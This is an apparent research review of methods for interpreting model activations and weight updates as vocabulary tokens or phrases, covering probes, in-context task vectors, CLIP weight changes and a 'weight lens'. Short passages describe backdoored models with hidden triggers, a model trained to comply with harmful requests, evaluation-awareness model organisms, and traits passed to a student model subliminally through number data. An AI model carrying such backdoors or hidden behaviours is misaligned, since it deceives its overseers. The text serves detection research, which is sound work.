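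In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took activations from models reasoning step by step and inserted them into runs where the model had to answer at once. Some activations led to the correct answer and others didn't. Linear probes told the two kinds apart with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.80 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

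They then compared each probe's weight vector, w, with its activation pattern, which is found by multiplying the covariance matrix of the activations by w. In the toy example, this calculation removes the noise term and gives a vector along (1, 0, 0). Across 150 probes, the pattern was almost identical to the difference between the two groups' average activations (median cosine 0.99). The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, so about 9 and 5 per cent of the weights' squared length lay along the pattern. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built their own directions from averages instead of probe weights.

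In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to identify important reasoning steps in five models solving mathematics problems. They counted a step as important if the model could no longer reach the right answer without it. The probes were 75 to 86 per cent accurate, where guessing would give 50. When the researchers projected the probe weights onto vocabulary tokens with the logit lens, they found no meaningful tokens in any layer of any model. The list for one layer began "MUT, alja, Haarlem, Hughes, Cartoon".

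The null result may have occurred because no single word expresses importance, because the logit lens fails in the middle layers, or because the probe's weights mostly cancel noise. The last explanation is especially likely because the probe combined all layers in one classifier, so the weights for one layer could offset noise from another. Projecting the difference in average activations through both the Jacobian lens and the logit lens would help distinguish between these explanations.

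Activation differences avoid the noise-cancelling problem because they are differences of averages and involve no classifier. The output directions of ΔW, which come from training the model itself, also avoid it.

### Controls for probes

A probe can also be accurate for the wrong reason, so in 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe could learn without the property. In their original version, every word type gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and a probe of the same design can learn these labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control probe's score. A probe that scores well on both tasks has low selectivity, so its accuracy is weak evidence of the property.

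Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted the idea to reasoning chains, where a probe might do well just by detecting an activation's position in the chain. In one control, they gave each position a fixed random label. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, so a probe could learn only each position's success rate. On Llama, the control probes had AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.55, compared with 0.84 for the real probes.

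Nikankin and colleagues trained probes on random labels and got 50 per cent accuracy, as expected. Probes on a randomly initialised model did better than chance but worse than those on trained models, so some of the accuracy comes from features present even in an untrained network.

These controls test whether the property can be predicted from the activations. They don't show whether w names the property, because the whale detector above would pass all of them.

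### Every vector has a top-token list

The opposite mistake is to find meaning in a list that has none. Every vector, even a random one, has a highest-scoring token. In the toy model, the arbitrary vector (0.3, −0.5, 0.8) scores 1.3 for "court", 0.1 for "whale", −0.3 for "the" and −0.7 for "sea". Someone who expected a legal task could wrongly take the high score for "court" as confirmation.

A random vector's list of top tokens looks more convincing in a real vocabulary. If there are 150,000 tokens and the vector's scores follow a bell curve, the top token will typically score about 4.4 standard deviations above the average because there are so many candidates. If that token is "whale", and its vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the vector for "whales", then "whales" will score about 4.0 standard deviations above the average on average, enough for a place in the top ten. Several forms of one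 word in a list are therefore weaker evidence of meaning than they seem.

One of the token lists from Nikankin and colleagues could easily mislead a reader into thinking that their probe, which was trained on mathematics, tracks numbers. The top tokens at layer 23 included "037", "770", "944" and "071". However, the researchers found that the count of numbers in a step was only weakly correlated with the predictions of their main probe, and the lists for other layers had nothing to do with numbers.

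The lens itself can be biased towards certain tokens. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers of their model, so a word that recurs across layers doesn't necessarily reflect the task.

### A fair test

To show that a token list names a task, researchers have to decide beforehand which words would count. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this when it tests whether the Jacobian lens can predict a specially trained model's behaviour. It takes one of its lists of evaluation-related words and its range of layers (38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth) from Gurnee and colleagues, so neither choice could depend on the labels the test was meant to predict.

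Choosing the words in advance doesn't rule out chance matches when there are many lists to search. Petrowitsch and colleagues project four output directions for each of two writers, with both signs, which gives 16 lists per layer, or 512 in a model with 32 layers. If the directions were random and independent and the vocabulary had 150,000 tokens, a chosen word would have a 3 per cent chance of appearing in the top ten of at least one of those 512 lists. With 20 acceptable words, the chance that at least one appears would be about 50 per cent. Researchers should therefore report each chosen word's rank in every layer, including layers where it ranks 80,000th, and decide in advance how to combine the layers.

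The same procedure should then be run on random updates. For output directions, the same number of random directions is enough, since normalisation removes any difference in length. For ΔWx or an activation difference, each matrix in the random update should match the magnitude of the corresponding real one. The resulting ranks show what the search finds by chance, including any tokens that the lens tends to rank highly regardless of the update.

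A neutral control is a stricter test because it has also been fine-tuned. Petrowitsch and colleagues studied models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. For each model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be false. The first was a set of refusal words in the lists for a model trained to comply with harmful requests. The second was the trigger's high rank in the readers' input directions. The trigger ranked just as high in the control, because both models had learned to read it, although only the backdoored model had learned to act on it.

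Such a test measures how well a projection works on a known task. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their score as a yardstick and not a detector, because someone inspecting an unfamiliar model has no list of words to look for.

Finally, the direction has to affect the behaviour. For a weight update, one can delete a single piece, σuvᵀ, from the fine-tuned model and check whether the behaviour weakens, then do the same with an equally strong piece whose tokens are unrelated. If only the first deletion weakens the behaviour, the direction matters, but its tokens may still reflect a part of it that has no effect. Todd and colleagues' rebuilt antonym vector, for example, had the right top tokens but almost none of the effect. A stricter test, following Gurnee and colleagues, would split u into the part made of token vectors and the remainder, then add each back separately at equal size.

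## Reading in-context task vectors as tokens

The best-known experiment that reads a "task vector" as words involved no fine-tuning. Hendel and colleagues took activations from language models processing examples in a prompt and projected them onto the vocabulary. For a translation task, the resulting list included "English" and "translate". Because these in-context task vectors are activations, the lists are not evidence about fine-tuning task vectors, which are differences in weights.

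### Separating the task from the query

Suppose a prompt lists several countries with their capitals and ends with a new country and an arrow. By the middle layers, the activation at that last arrow may contain the task, the new country and perhaps the answer, so Hendel and colleagues used a dummy query when they extracted the vector. Blocking the arrow's access to the query instead worked poorly. They chose the layer for extracting and inserting the vector by trying different ones on separate test prompts, and the best layer was at a similar intermediate depth in all the models.

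The inserted vector even overrode examples of a different task. Given examples of picking the last item in a list, the model did so 95 per cent of the time. With the vector for picking the first item inserted into the same kind of prompt, it picked the first item 78 per cent of the time.

### Fifty vectors per task

Hendel and colleagues tested how much the vector depends on the prompt by extracting 50 vectors for each task from Meta's LLaMA 7B, using different examples and a different dummy query each time. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. Each task formed its own cluster, and tasks of the same kind, such as translation, were near each other. t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so the distances between the original vectors are better evidence. By that measure too, vectors for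 the same task were closer to each other than to vectors for other tasks.

Shared words alone could produce such clusters. Prompts full of country names would probably give similar vectors even if those vectors did not encode the task of naming capitals. But two pairs of tasks have the same kind of input and almost the same possible answers: picking the first or last item in a list, and naming the next or previous letter of the alphabet. If the tasks within each pair form separate clusters, as the plot indicates, the vectors must also reflect the relation between input and answer.

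### What the token lists contain

Hendel and colleagues printed the 20 highest-scoring tokens for four of their 18 tasks. In LLaMA 13B, the lists contained these tokens:

| Task | Tokens that fit the task | Some other tokens | Accuracy with the vector | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous letter | alphabet, preceding | unknown, Cad, zA | 34% | 50% |
| French to English | English, translate | Mason, immer, Santi | 54% | 72% |
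| Verb to "-ing" form | partici, eing | cin, thats, Lorenzo | 96% | 96% |
| Country to capital | capital, cities | its, Conc, Wars | 84% | 86% |

The words that describe the tasks did not appear in the prompts, so the model did not copy them from there. But how well a vector's tokens describe its task does not reliably predict how well the vector works. "Alphabet" and "preceding" are the clearest description in the table, and they come from the least accurate of the model's 18 vectors, though the model also struggled with that task when it had the examples. The vector for "-ing" forms lost no accuracy, yet its first eight tokens have no obvious connection with verbs.

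The paper has no lists from random vectors for comparison, and the researchers knew the tasks when they marked the fitting tokens. Comparing the four lists with each other provides a rough check. Six tokens ("cin", "etc", "ulo", "gram", "Conc" and "Isabel") appear in two lists each. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, four random lists of 20 would share fewer than 0.1 tokens on average, so some tokens probably rank high for reasons unrelated to the specific task. For example, "gram" ranks even higher in the translation list than in the list for "-ing" forms, so it may not be a sign of grammar in the latter. "Preceding", "translate" and "capital" each appear only in the list for their own task, so they pass this check.

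### Naming the task or listing its answers

"Capital" describes the task of naming a country's capital, while "Paris" is merely a possible answer. Three models gave quite different mixtures of the two:

| Model | First seven tokens | Accuracy with the vector | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | Paris, its, capital, central, Conc, cities, administrative | 84% | 86% |
| GPT-J | London, Paris, New, West, Berlin, South, Tokyo | 72% | 80% |
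| Pythia 12B | the, in, a, C, N, B, L | 58% | 82% |

With neither the vector nor the examples, all three models had accuracy below 20 per cent. Only LLaMA's list names the task. GPT-J's list is mostly cities and parts of city names, and somebody who didn't know the task might guess "cities" or "travel". It also includes Chicago and Philadelphia, which are not national capitals. Pythia's list is mostly single uppercase letters, which may be the beginnings of city names but would fit many other tasks. Pythia's vector still roughly tripled the model's accuracy.

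Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, explain why answers should appear in these lists. They analyse a simplified transformer in which each token's vector has one half for an input x and another for an output y. The arrows start as zeros. The first attention layer then fills each arrow with a weighted sum of the examples:

z = (α₁ Σ βᵢxᵢ, α₂ Σ βᵢyᵢ)

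Here βᵢ is the weight of example i, and α₁ and α₂ scale the two halves. The model reads its final answer from the output half of the last token. Applying the same step to z therefore gives a multiple of Σ βᵢyᵢ, a weighted sum of the answers in the examples.

GPT-J's lists fit this explanation well. All 20 tokens in its list for the "-ing" task are "-ing" forms, such as "getting" and "storing". Its list for French to English begins "other, name, the, true". These are English words, as the task's answers are, even though the list looks meaningless.

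A blend of answers can also produce a word that seems to name the task. Suppose the examples' answers are Paris, Rome, Tokyo and Cairo, and their token vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. In an equal blend, each city scores 0.25, where a token's score is its dot product with the blend. If the vector for "capital" has a dot product of 0.4 with each city, it scores 4 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.4. "Capital" then ranks first, even though the blend was made only from the four answers.

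LLaMA's "capital" and "cities" are therefore weak evidence that its vector represents the task. "Translate" and "preceding" are better evidence, since they don't describe what English words or letters have in common. Comparing the token lists for the next-letter and previous-letter tasks would be a good test. The two tasks have nearly the same answers, so a vector that only blends the answers should give nearly the same tokens for both, whereas a vector that represents the rule could give "preceding" for one and "following" for the other. Hendel and colleagues printed only the previous-letter list.

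### Does a real model blend its examples?

Dong and colleagues prove their result for a transformer with a simplified form of attention, trained on artificial regression problems. To check for the same process in real language models, they traced which tokens influenced each other at each layer. All the example answers influenced the last arrow in the prompt just before the layer where inserting the vector worked best. They also perturbed one example at a time and measured how much the vector changed. Later examples generally had more influence, close to the weights their theory predicts.

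They then derived a kind of task on which the vector should fail. In the simplified model, ordinary in-context learning estimates the mapping from inputs to outputs as a matrix, Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ, which can combine many independent directions. An inserted vector acts as a single blended example, so the estimate becomes

W = (Σ βᵢyᵢ)(Σ βᵢxᵢ)ᵀ

Every output of this matrix is a multiple of one vector, Σ βᵢyᵢ. If W has to turn x into y and also y back into x, both must lie along that vector, and the only solutions are y = x and y = −x. The vector should therefore fail when a prompt mixes a task with its reverse, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C". Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt:

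| Task | One direction, examples | One direction, vector | Both directions, examples | Both directions, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English to Italian | 84% | 78% | 70% | 47% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |

On the mixed letter task, the vector usually led to the right letter but not reliably to the right case. The vector still worked on two mixed tasks, as the theory allows. Accuracy with the vector was 98 per cent on copying a letter, where y = x. On antonyms, which Dong and colleagues treat as the case y = −x, it was 73 per cent, compared with 83 per cent with the examples.

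The theory predicted both the failures and the exceptions, which is good evidence that the vector blends its examples. The vector can still work better than one ordinary example. On grammatical tasks, Llama-13B reached 85 per cent with the vector and 56 per cent with a single example in the prompt. A blend of ten examples may work better because it averages out the peculiarities of each. The theory leaves out much of a real transformer, including its normalisation and the interaction between many layers, so real vectors may contain information about the rule alongside the blended answers.

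### Vectors that work but are hard to read

Many tasks have no typical set of answers. An instruction to avoid commas, for example, can apply to text on any subject. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for six such instructions from Llama models: use no commas, add a title, divide the answer into sections, put it in quotation marks, highlight a given number of sections, and write entirely in capital letters.

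They did not use examples of the tasks. For each instruction, they ran an instruction-tuned model on more than 400 pairs of prompts, with and without the instruction, and averaged the differences in activations:

v = average of [h(with instruction) − h(without instruction)]

The subtraction should cancel most of what the two prompts share, such as the topic. Like the vectors from examples, v comes from changing the prompt while the weights stay fixed.

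They then added v to the activations of the base model, which had not had instruction tuning. For each input, they added just enough to bring the activation's component along v up to its average value in the instruction-tuned model. The measure of success was the share of the gap between the two models that this closed:

R = (accuracy with v − base accuracy) / (instruction-tuned accuracy − base accuracy)

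If the base model follows an instruction 20 per cent of the time, the instruction-tuned model 70 per cent and the base model with v 50 per cent, R is 0.6. In Llama-3.2-3B, recovery peaked clearly in the middle-to-late layers for all six instructions. Versions with 8 and 13 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

The vocabulary projections were much less successful. Sun and colleagues projected the best-layer vectors for six instructions from the 3-billion-parameter model. The vectors for instructions about visible structure gave some recognisable words about format, but the rest gave diffuse lists with no clear connection to the task. The researchers had selected these six instructions because their vectors worked, while the vectors for others in the same benchmark were too weak to use. The result therefore shows that a working vector can be hard to read, but not how common this is.

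Sun and colleagues suggest that the vectors represent an abstract state that controls the output, rather than a trace of the instruction's wording. That is plausible, but an unreadable list of tokens can't establish it, because projections from middle layers may also be unreadable for the reasons given in the previous section. Reading only the top tokens could also miss the informative ones. For example, a vector that stops a model from using commas may work mainly by lowering the comma's score, which would put the comma at the bottom of the list.

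Their analysis of individual neurons suggests that readability depends partly on how close a component is to the output. For the instruction to write in capital letters, the projections of neurons after the layer where they extracted v were fairly easy to interpret, while those of earlier neurons were more abstract. The earlier neurons still mattered, because disabling a relatively small set of them made the model abruptly stop following the instruction.

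A vector can therefore control what a model does without being readable as tokens. Todd and colleagues' rebuilt antonym vector was readable but did not work. The token list for an in-context vector can suggest what the task is, but only an intervention can show whether the vector makes the model perform it.

Researchers can also describe these vectors with sparse autoencoders instead of vocabulary tokens. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers interpret each direction by looking at the texts where it is active. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding for In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) found that a small number of these directions could approximate in-context task vectors in Gemma-1 2B, a small open model from Google. Adding some of these directions to the model's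 activations made it perform a task without examples. Other directions were active earlier in the prompt, where an example had just completed the task.

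## Describing CLIP's weight changes in words

A weight change in CLIP is easier to put into words than one in a language model, because CLIP places images and text in the same space. Training pulled each image's vector towards the vector for its caption and away from those for other captions. Researchers can therefore compare a direction from the image encoder with whole phrases, such as "close-up of a textured mesh", whereas the vocabulary projections in the previous sections score only single tokens.

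### From the image encoder to the shared space

CLIP's image encoder is usually a transformer. It cuts the picture into patches and gives each patch a position in the residual stream. One extra position, the class token, collects information about the whole picture. After the last layer, a matrix P carries the class token's vector into the shared space. Leaving out normalisation,

image vector = P h_final

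h_final is a sum of what the layers added, so the image vector is the sum of P times each layer's contribution. We can also multiply an output direction u of a weight update by P, and the cosine between Pu and a phrase's vector measures how well the phrase fits u.

This calculation treats every layer as if it wrote directly to the output. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) tested this assumption in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* by replacing the direct contributions of some layers with their averages over many images and measuring accuracy on ImageNet. Doing this to all the multilayer perceptrons in CLIP ViT-L/14 lowered accuracy only from 75.3 to 74.1 per cent. Doing it to all the attention layers except the last four also had little effect. Earlier layers therefore affect the output mostly through later layers, and multiplying by P leaves out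 this indirect effect.

### TextSpan

Gandelsman and colleagues designed an algorithm called TextSpan to describe the attention heads of pre-trained CLIP models. It needs a head's outputs on a set of images and a pool of candidate phrases, for which they used general image descriptions written by ChatGPT. It then works as follows:

1. Compute the dot product of every phrase vector with every output.
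2. Choose the phrase whose dot products vary most from image to image.
3. Remove the chosen phrase's direction from all the outputs and all the other phrases.
4. Repeat until there are enough phrases.

Suppose a head's outputs on four images are (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1), and the pool contains "red" (1, 0), "crimson" (0.8, 0.6) and "round" (0, 1). The variances of their dot products with the outputs are 9, 6.1 and 1, so TextSpan chooses "red". Removing that direction leaves outputs of (0, 1) or (0, −1) and turns "crimson" into (0, 0.6). The variance is now 0.36 for "crimson" and 1 for "round", so TextSpan chooses "round" second. This removal, the third step, stops near-synonyms from filling the list.

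The top phrases for many heads shared a theme. One head's phrases were about the number of things in the picture, another's were about letters, and a third's named places such as the Arizona desert and Seoul.

### Phrases for cars and textures

The doctoral thesis of Crisostomi (2026), *Model Merging*, applies TextSpan to task singular vectors in place of a head's outputs on images. The vectors come from a method for combining fine-tuned CLIP models, which Crisostomi, Zirilli and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MASS*. For each new image, the method works out which tasks' weight changes to use. If z is the image's activation at a chosen layer and the columns of V_i are the strongest input directions of task i, it computes

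r_i = ‖z − V_i V_iᵀ z‖

Here r_i is the length of the part of z that task i's directions can't account for. The method favours the tasks with the smallest r_i. It reached up to about 98 per cent of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models, so the directions are good at identifying tasks. The phrases were used to check whether the directions identify tasks through the content of the images.

TextSpan gave "image of a car" for the Cars dataset and "close-up of a textured mesh" for the texture dataset, DTD. These phrases came from layer 21 of 24 in ViT-L/14 and layer 10 of 12 in the smaller ViT-B/32. The two models gave nearly identical phrases for the same task, even though their weights can't be compared directly.

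Crisostomi reports no score for how well the phrases fit and no results for random vectors. But the tasks partly serve as controls for each other, because Cars and DTD would have given similar phrases if TextSpan favoured certain ones regardless of its input. The agreement between the two models also makes a chance match less likely, though a shared pool of phrases and similar text encoders would also make agreement more likely.

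In early layers, the phrases were unrelated to the task. TextSpan returned "image with a penguin" for DTD and "photo taken in Santorini" for the handwritten digits of MNIST. A lack of suitable phrases probably doesn't explain the MNIST result if the original pool was used, because that pool includes phrases such as "an image of the number 3". Like the vocabulary projections, TextSpan always returns a result, even when it doesn't fit.

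Crisostomi concludes that early layers encode generic features and later ones specialise. That may be right, but P is also unreliable for early layers, so the phrases assigned to them could be irrelevant even if their weight changes were specific to the task. One result from the thesis favours this second explanation. For STL10, a dataset of animals and vehicles, the method recognised the task best from layers 3 to 5 of ViT-B/32, so the early directions evidently contain information about the task, regardless of which phrases TextSpan would assign to them.

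### Decomposing one attention head

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) describes single directions within a head. Its method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), starts from the head's value–output matrix.

An attention head does two things. Its attention pattern determines which patches to take information from, and its value–output matrix determines what information to pass on. The matrix is a product of two smaller ones. Written so that the input comes on the right, as elsewhere in this report, it is

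W_VO = W_O W_V

In ViT-L/14, W_V reduces a vector of 1,024 entries to 64, and W_O expands the result back to 1,024, so a head's output can span at most 64 independent directions. Many pairs of W_V and W_O have the same product, as with the two factors of a LoRA adapter, and working with the product avoids that ambiguity.

Singular value decomposition then splits the matrix into up to 64 pieces. Gentile and colleagues mostly study the output directions of the last four layers, a total of 4,096 directions in 64 heads. They use P to map each direction into the shared space. CLIP's image and text vectors form two separate clusters, so Gentile and colleagues also subtract the average image vector from the direction and the average text vector from the phrases. They call the method data-free, although the average image vector comes from a large image collection.

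### The COMP scoring rule

The simplest description of a direction would be the phrases closest to it. For a direction that stands for a red apple, though, the list might contain only words for red. Gentile and colleagues instead approximate the direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases with no negative weights. Their algorithm, Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit or COMP, adds one phrase at a time. The score of a candidate phrase g is

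score(g) = r · g + λ × (average similarity of g to the phrases already chosen)

where r is the part of the direction that the chosen phrases don't yet explain. The first term rewards a better reconstruction and the second a more coherent list. After each choice, the algorithm recalculates all the weights and r.

For example, suppose the direction is (0.9, 0.2, 0.3) and the phrases are "red" (1, 0, 0), "scarlet" (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "hiking" (0, 0, 1). "Red" is chosen first, with a score of 0.9, which leaves r = (0, 0.2, 0.3). If λ is 0, "hiking" then scores 0.3 and "scarlet" 0.16, so the description becomes "red, hiking". If λ is 0.3, the value used in the fine-tuning study, the score for "scarlet" rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 to 0.34, where 0.6 is its dot product with "red", and the description becomes "red, scarlet".

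The second description is easier to read but leaves out more of the direction, with an unexplained part of length 0.3 instead of 0.2. A coherent list is also weak evidence of a coherent direction. Five flower names in a COMP list, for example, are not independent evidence that the direction is about flowers, because λ favours phrases that resemble the first choice.

Gentile and colleagues found that choosing the closest phrases gave coherent lists but poor reconstructions. Setting λ = 0 had the opposite result, and COMP came between the two on both measures. No method reconstructed every direction fully, even with 50 phrases. In the pre-trained ViT-L/14, COMP's phrases for one head's strongest direction included "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". For another head's strongest direction, COMP returned "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

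They also tested whether such descriptions predict what a direction does. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds against the wrong kind of background, such as a waterbird on land, and CLIP often relies on the background to classify the bird. The researchers had the language model GPT-5-mini rate how strongly each direction's phrases referred to a place, then set the strength of the high-scoring directions to zero.

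| Change to the model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the hardest group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Remove as many random directions | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Remove whole heads chosen with TextSpan | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Remove directions described as places | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random removals make this a strong result. The descriptions identified directions that carried background information, without labelled training images. But the result concerns directions in the pre-trained model, not a weight change.

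### Fine-tuning on flowers, pets and birds

For the weight changes, Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14 on three datasets: Flowers 102, Oxford Pets and the birds of CUB-200. They trained only the value and output matrices of the last four layers, for ten passes through the data, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA adapters of rank 8. For each head they computed

ΔW = W_VO(fine-tuned) − W_VO(pre-trained)

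and described its output directions, the task singular vectors, with five phrases each. GPT-5-mini then answered whether the phrases were relevant to the dataset's subject.

| Dataset | Some phrases | What counted as relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers 102 | alpine flowers, oriental photinia, camelia flower | Flowers, plants, gardening or nature in general |
| Oxford Pets | english bulldog, bordeaux mastiff, egyptian mau | Pets or animals in general |
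| CUB-200 | black catbird, red legged tinamous, chiffchaff | Birds or other animals, their habitats, behaviour, body parts and typical colours |

For all three datasets, most task singular vectors counted as relevant, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The paper gives the individual percentages only as bars in a chart.

The examples match the general subject of the training data better than its specific classes. CUB-200 includes the grey catbird but not the chiffchaff, a European and Asian bird. This would be expected if fine-tuning changed how the model handles birds in general, but it could also reflect which bird names are in the phrase pool.

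The percentages count every direction equally, however little it contributes to ΔW. Full fine-tuning can also produce up to 128 directions per head, compared with at most 16 for rank-8 LoRA adapters on both matrices. The limit is 128 because ΔW is the difference between two matrices of rank 64. Similar percentages for LoRA and full fine-tuning therefore don't necessarily mean that the two updates have similar content.

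### A small change in a stable set of directions

In the same experiment, the head's own directions barely moved. Gentile and colleagues paired each output direction of the pre-trained matrix with one from the fine-tuned matrix and combined the cosines of the pairs, ignoring sign. With c_n for the cosine of pair n and σ_n and σ′_n for the two strengths, the measure is approximately

similarity = √( Σ (c_n σ_n σ′_n)² / Σ (σ_n σ′_n)² )

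It was high across datasets and training methods. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly reweights a stable set of meaningful directions and does not learn entirely new features.

The two findings are compatible because they describe different matrices. For example, a head might write along "red" with strength 10 and along "plant" with strength 5. If fine-tuning on flowers raises the "plant" strength to 5.5, the head still has the same two directions, so the similarity is 1. But subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones cancels "red", so ΔW contains only the "plant" direction, with strength 0.5.

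However, the findings don't establish that fine-tuning reweighted existing directions. Suppose fine-tuning leaves both strengths unchanged but makes the input that used to produce "plant" also produce 0.5 of a new direction, "petal", perpendicular to the other two. That input now produces 5 parts "plant" and 0.5 parts "petal", which has a cosine of 0.995 with the old direction. The similarity for the whole head is 0.9997, even though the only direction in ΔW is "petal", which the head could not produce before.

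Almost any small update, including a random one, should also produce high similarity. A more informative check would be to measure how much of each task singular vector lies within the head's original 64 output directions. In a residual stream of 1,024 entries, a random vector would have about 6 per cent of its squared length there, so a much higher share would support reweighting.

But the arithmetic guarantees that part of the update lies within those directions. Writing ΔW_V and ΔW_O for the changes in the two matrices,

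ΔW = W_O ΔW_V + ΔW_O W_V + ΔW_O ΔW_V

The first term passes through the old output matrix, so it can only write to the subspace the head already wrote to, regardless of the fine-tuning data. If the head specialised in animals before fine-tuning, this term may well yield animal words even after training on flowers or cars.

### How easily a direction could pass

A head's existing theme can show up in its update, so the share of relevant directions means little without a baseline. Gentile and colleagues report no baseline. They didn't give the judge the directions of the unmodified heads or ask whether the flower model's directions were relevant to birds. Without these comparisons, we can't tell whether "the majority" is far above what the same procedure would find in any CLIP model or close to it.

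The pre-trained examples in the paper suggest that the baseline is well above zero. One direction of a colour head has "nashville warbler" as its highest-weighted phrase, followed by phrases about blue and yellow. This direction would count as relevant under the criteria for CUB-200 and Oxford Pets, even without fine-tuning. The winter direction, which includes "barren trees", would meet the criteria for Flowers 102.

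The judge's instructions made passing easier, because one relevant phrase out of five was enough and the judge did not see the phrases' weights. If each phrase independently had a 20 per cent chance of relating to nature, 67 per cent of lists would contain at least one that did. But the phrases are not independent, because COMP makes those in a list resemble each other. If either all five phrases related to nature or none did, only 20 per cent of lists would pass. The rate for an unmodified model presumably lies between such extremes, but it would have to be measured.

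GPT-5-mini may also make mistakes, and the paper doesn't compare its answers on this question with a person's. That matters less than the criteria, because recognising a bulldog as an animal is easy. A stricter test would show the judge the weights and ask it to choose which of several datasets a list came from.

The choice of phrase pool also affects the result. COMP used ConceptNet, a database of about 1.35 million concepts that includes many names of species and breeds. Gentile and colleagues compared it with three smaller pools, the smallest being TextSpan's 3,498 descriptions, and found that ConceptNet gave the best reconstructions of the pre-trained directions. They didn't repeat the fine-tuning study with the other pools, so it is unclear how much the percentages depend on using ConceptNet.

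A very large pool of phrases also makes chance matches closer. If the phrase vectors pointed in random directions in the shared 768-dimensional space, the best match for a random vector would have a cosine of about 0.18, five times the typical magnitude. Real phrases cluster, so the true figure may be lower. Running COMP on random vectors would measure both the true figure and the share of random vectors that the judge rates as relevant to flowers.

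The directions' signs are arbitrary, which adds a smaller uncertainty. COMP allows no negative weights, so u and −u can get quite different phrases. TextSpan has a related limitation. It chooses phrases by how much their dot products vary, so "Image of a car" may name an axis without showing which end is more car-like.

The most useful baseline would score all three fine-tuned models against all three subjects. If the flower model's directions passed the flower test much more often than the bird model's did, the difference would have to come from the training data. Oxford Pets and CUB-200 would first need narrower criteria, because their current ones accept any animal. Also scoring the unmodified heads would take little extra work, since the Waterbirds experiment had already produced descriptions of all 4,096 directions.

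### Late layers only

These results cover only part of a normal task vector. Gentile and colleagues trained only two kinds of matrix in four of the 24 layers, so all the adaptation happened where their method works best. Ordinary full fine-tuning can also change the earlier layers, the multilayer perceptrons and the matrices that determine the attention pattern. A model trained that way might store much of what it learns about flowers in weights that neither COMP nor TextSpan can describe.

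Even among the last four layers, COMP's descriptions of the pre-trained heads were more coherent and faithful in the later ones. Gentile and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may represent simpler visual features, for which ConceptNet has few words, or that their directions may not yet line up with P. One could distinguish between these explanations by mapping the directions to the last layer using an estimate of their effect on it, as the Jacobian lens does for language models.

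Neither study tests whether the part of a weight change that can be described in words causes the change in the model's behavior. The Waterbirds experiment ran this kind of test on the pre-trained model by deleting directions, but nobody has deleted the task singular vectors described by flower phrases.

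## Reading a language model's weight changes as tokens

Language models allow a stricter test than CLIP, because a model can acquire a preference from training text that never mentions it. If a method finds "owl" in the weights of a model trained only on lists of numbers, the word can't have come from the training text. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues ran this test in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), using a method they call the weight lens.

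### Preferences learned from numbers

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. Amjith and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded replies containing anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on 100,000 of the rest. These students named the owl as their favourite animal in 9 per cent of their answers, while students of a teacher that loved crimson named that colour in 65 per cent. The transfer occurs only when the teacher and student share a base model.

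The main experiment has 30 students, five each for owl, cat, eagle, crimson, teal and purple. Each is a rank-8 LoRA adapter for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model. The neutral controls are students trained on numbers from a teacher that was given no instruction.

### From the update to word scores

The weight lens first finds a direction for each candidate word. The researchers run the base model on four short phrases that end in the word, such as "This is a cat", and average the activations at the word's last token. They subtract the average for the other candidates and scale the result to length 1, which gives the word direction τ_w. The score of the word is

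s(w) = Σ_m ‖τ_wᵀ ΔW_m‖²

The sum covers the two matrices in each layer that add to the residual stream, for nine of the later layers. A word scores highly if the weight update writes strongly along that word's direction, regardless of the input.

Singular value decomposition shows what the score adds up. Because the input directions are perpendicular, each term of the sum equals

σ₁²(τ_w · u₁)² + σ₂²(τ_w · u₂)² + …

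The update from the first section has rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1). Its output directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the squares of its singular values are 8 and 2. A word with direction (0.6, 0.8) scores 8 × 0.36 + 2 × 0.64 = 4.16. A word with direction (0.8, 0.6) scores 5.84, because it lies closer to (1, 0), the stronger output direction.

The formula counts every output direction of the update, not just the strongest few. Doubling the update multiplies every score by four, so the update's length doesn't affect the ranking. Squaring makes the arbitrary signs of u irrelevant, but it also hides whether the update pushes the model towards a word or away from it.

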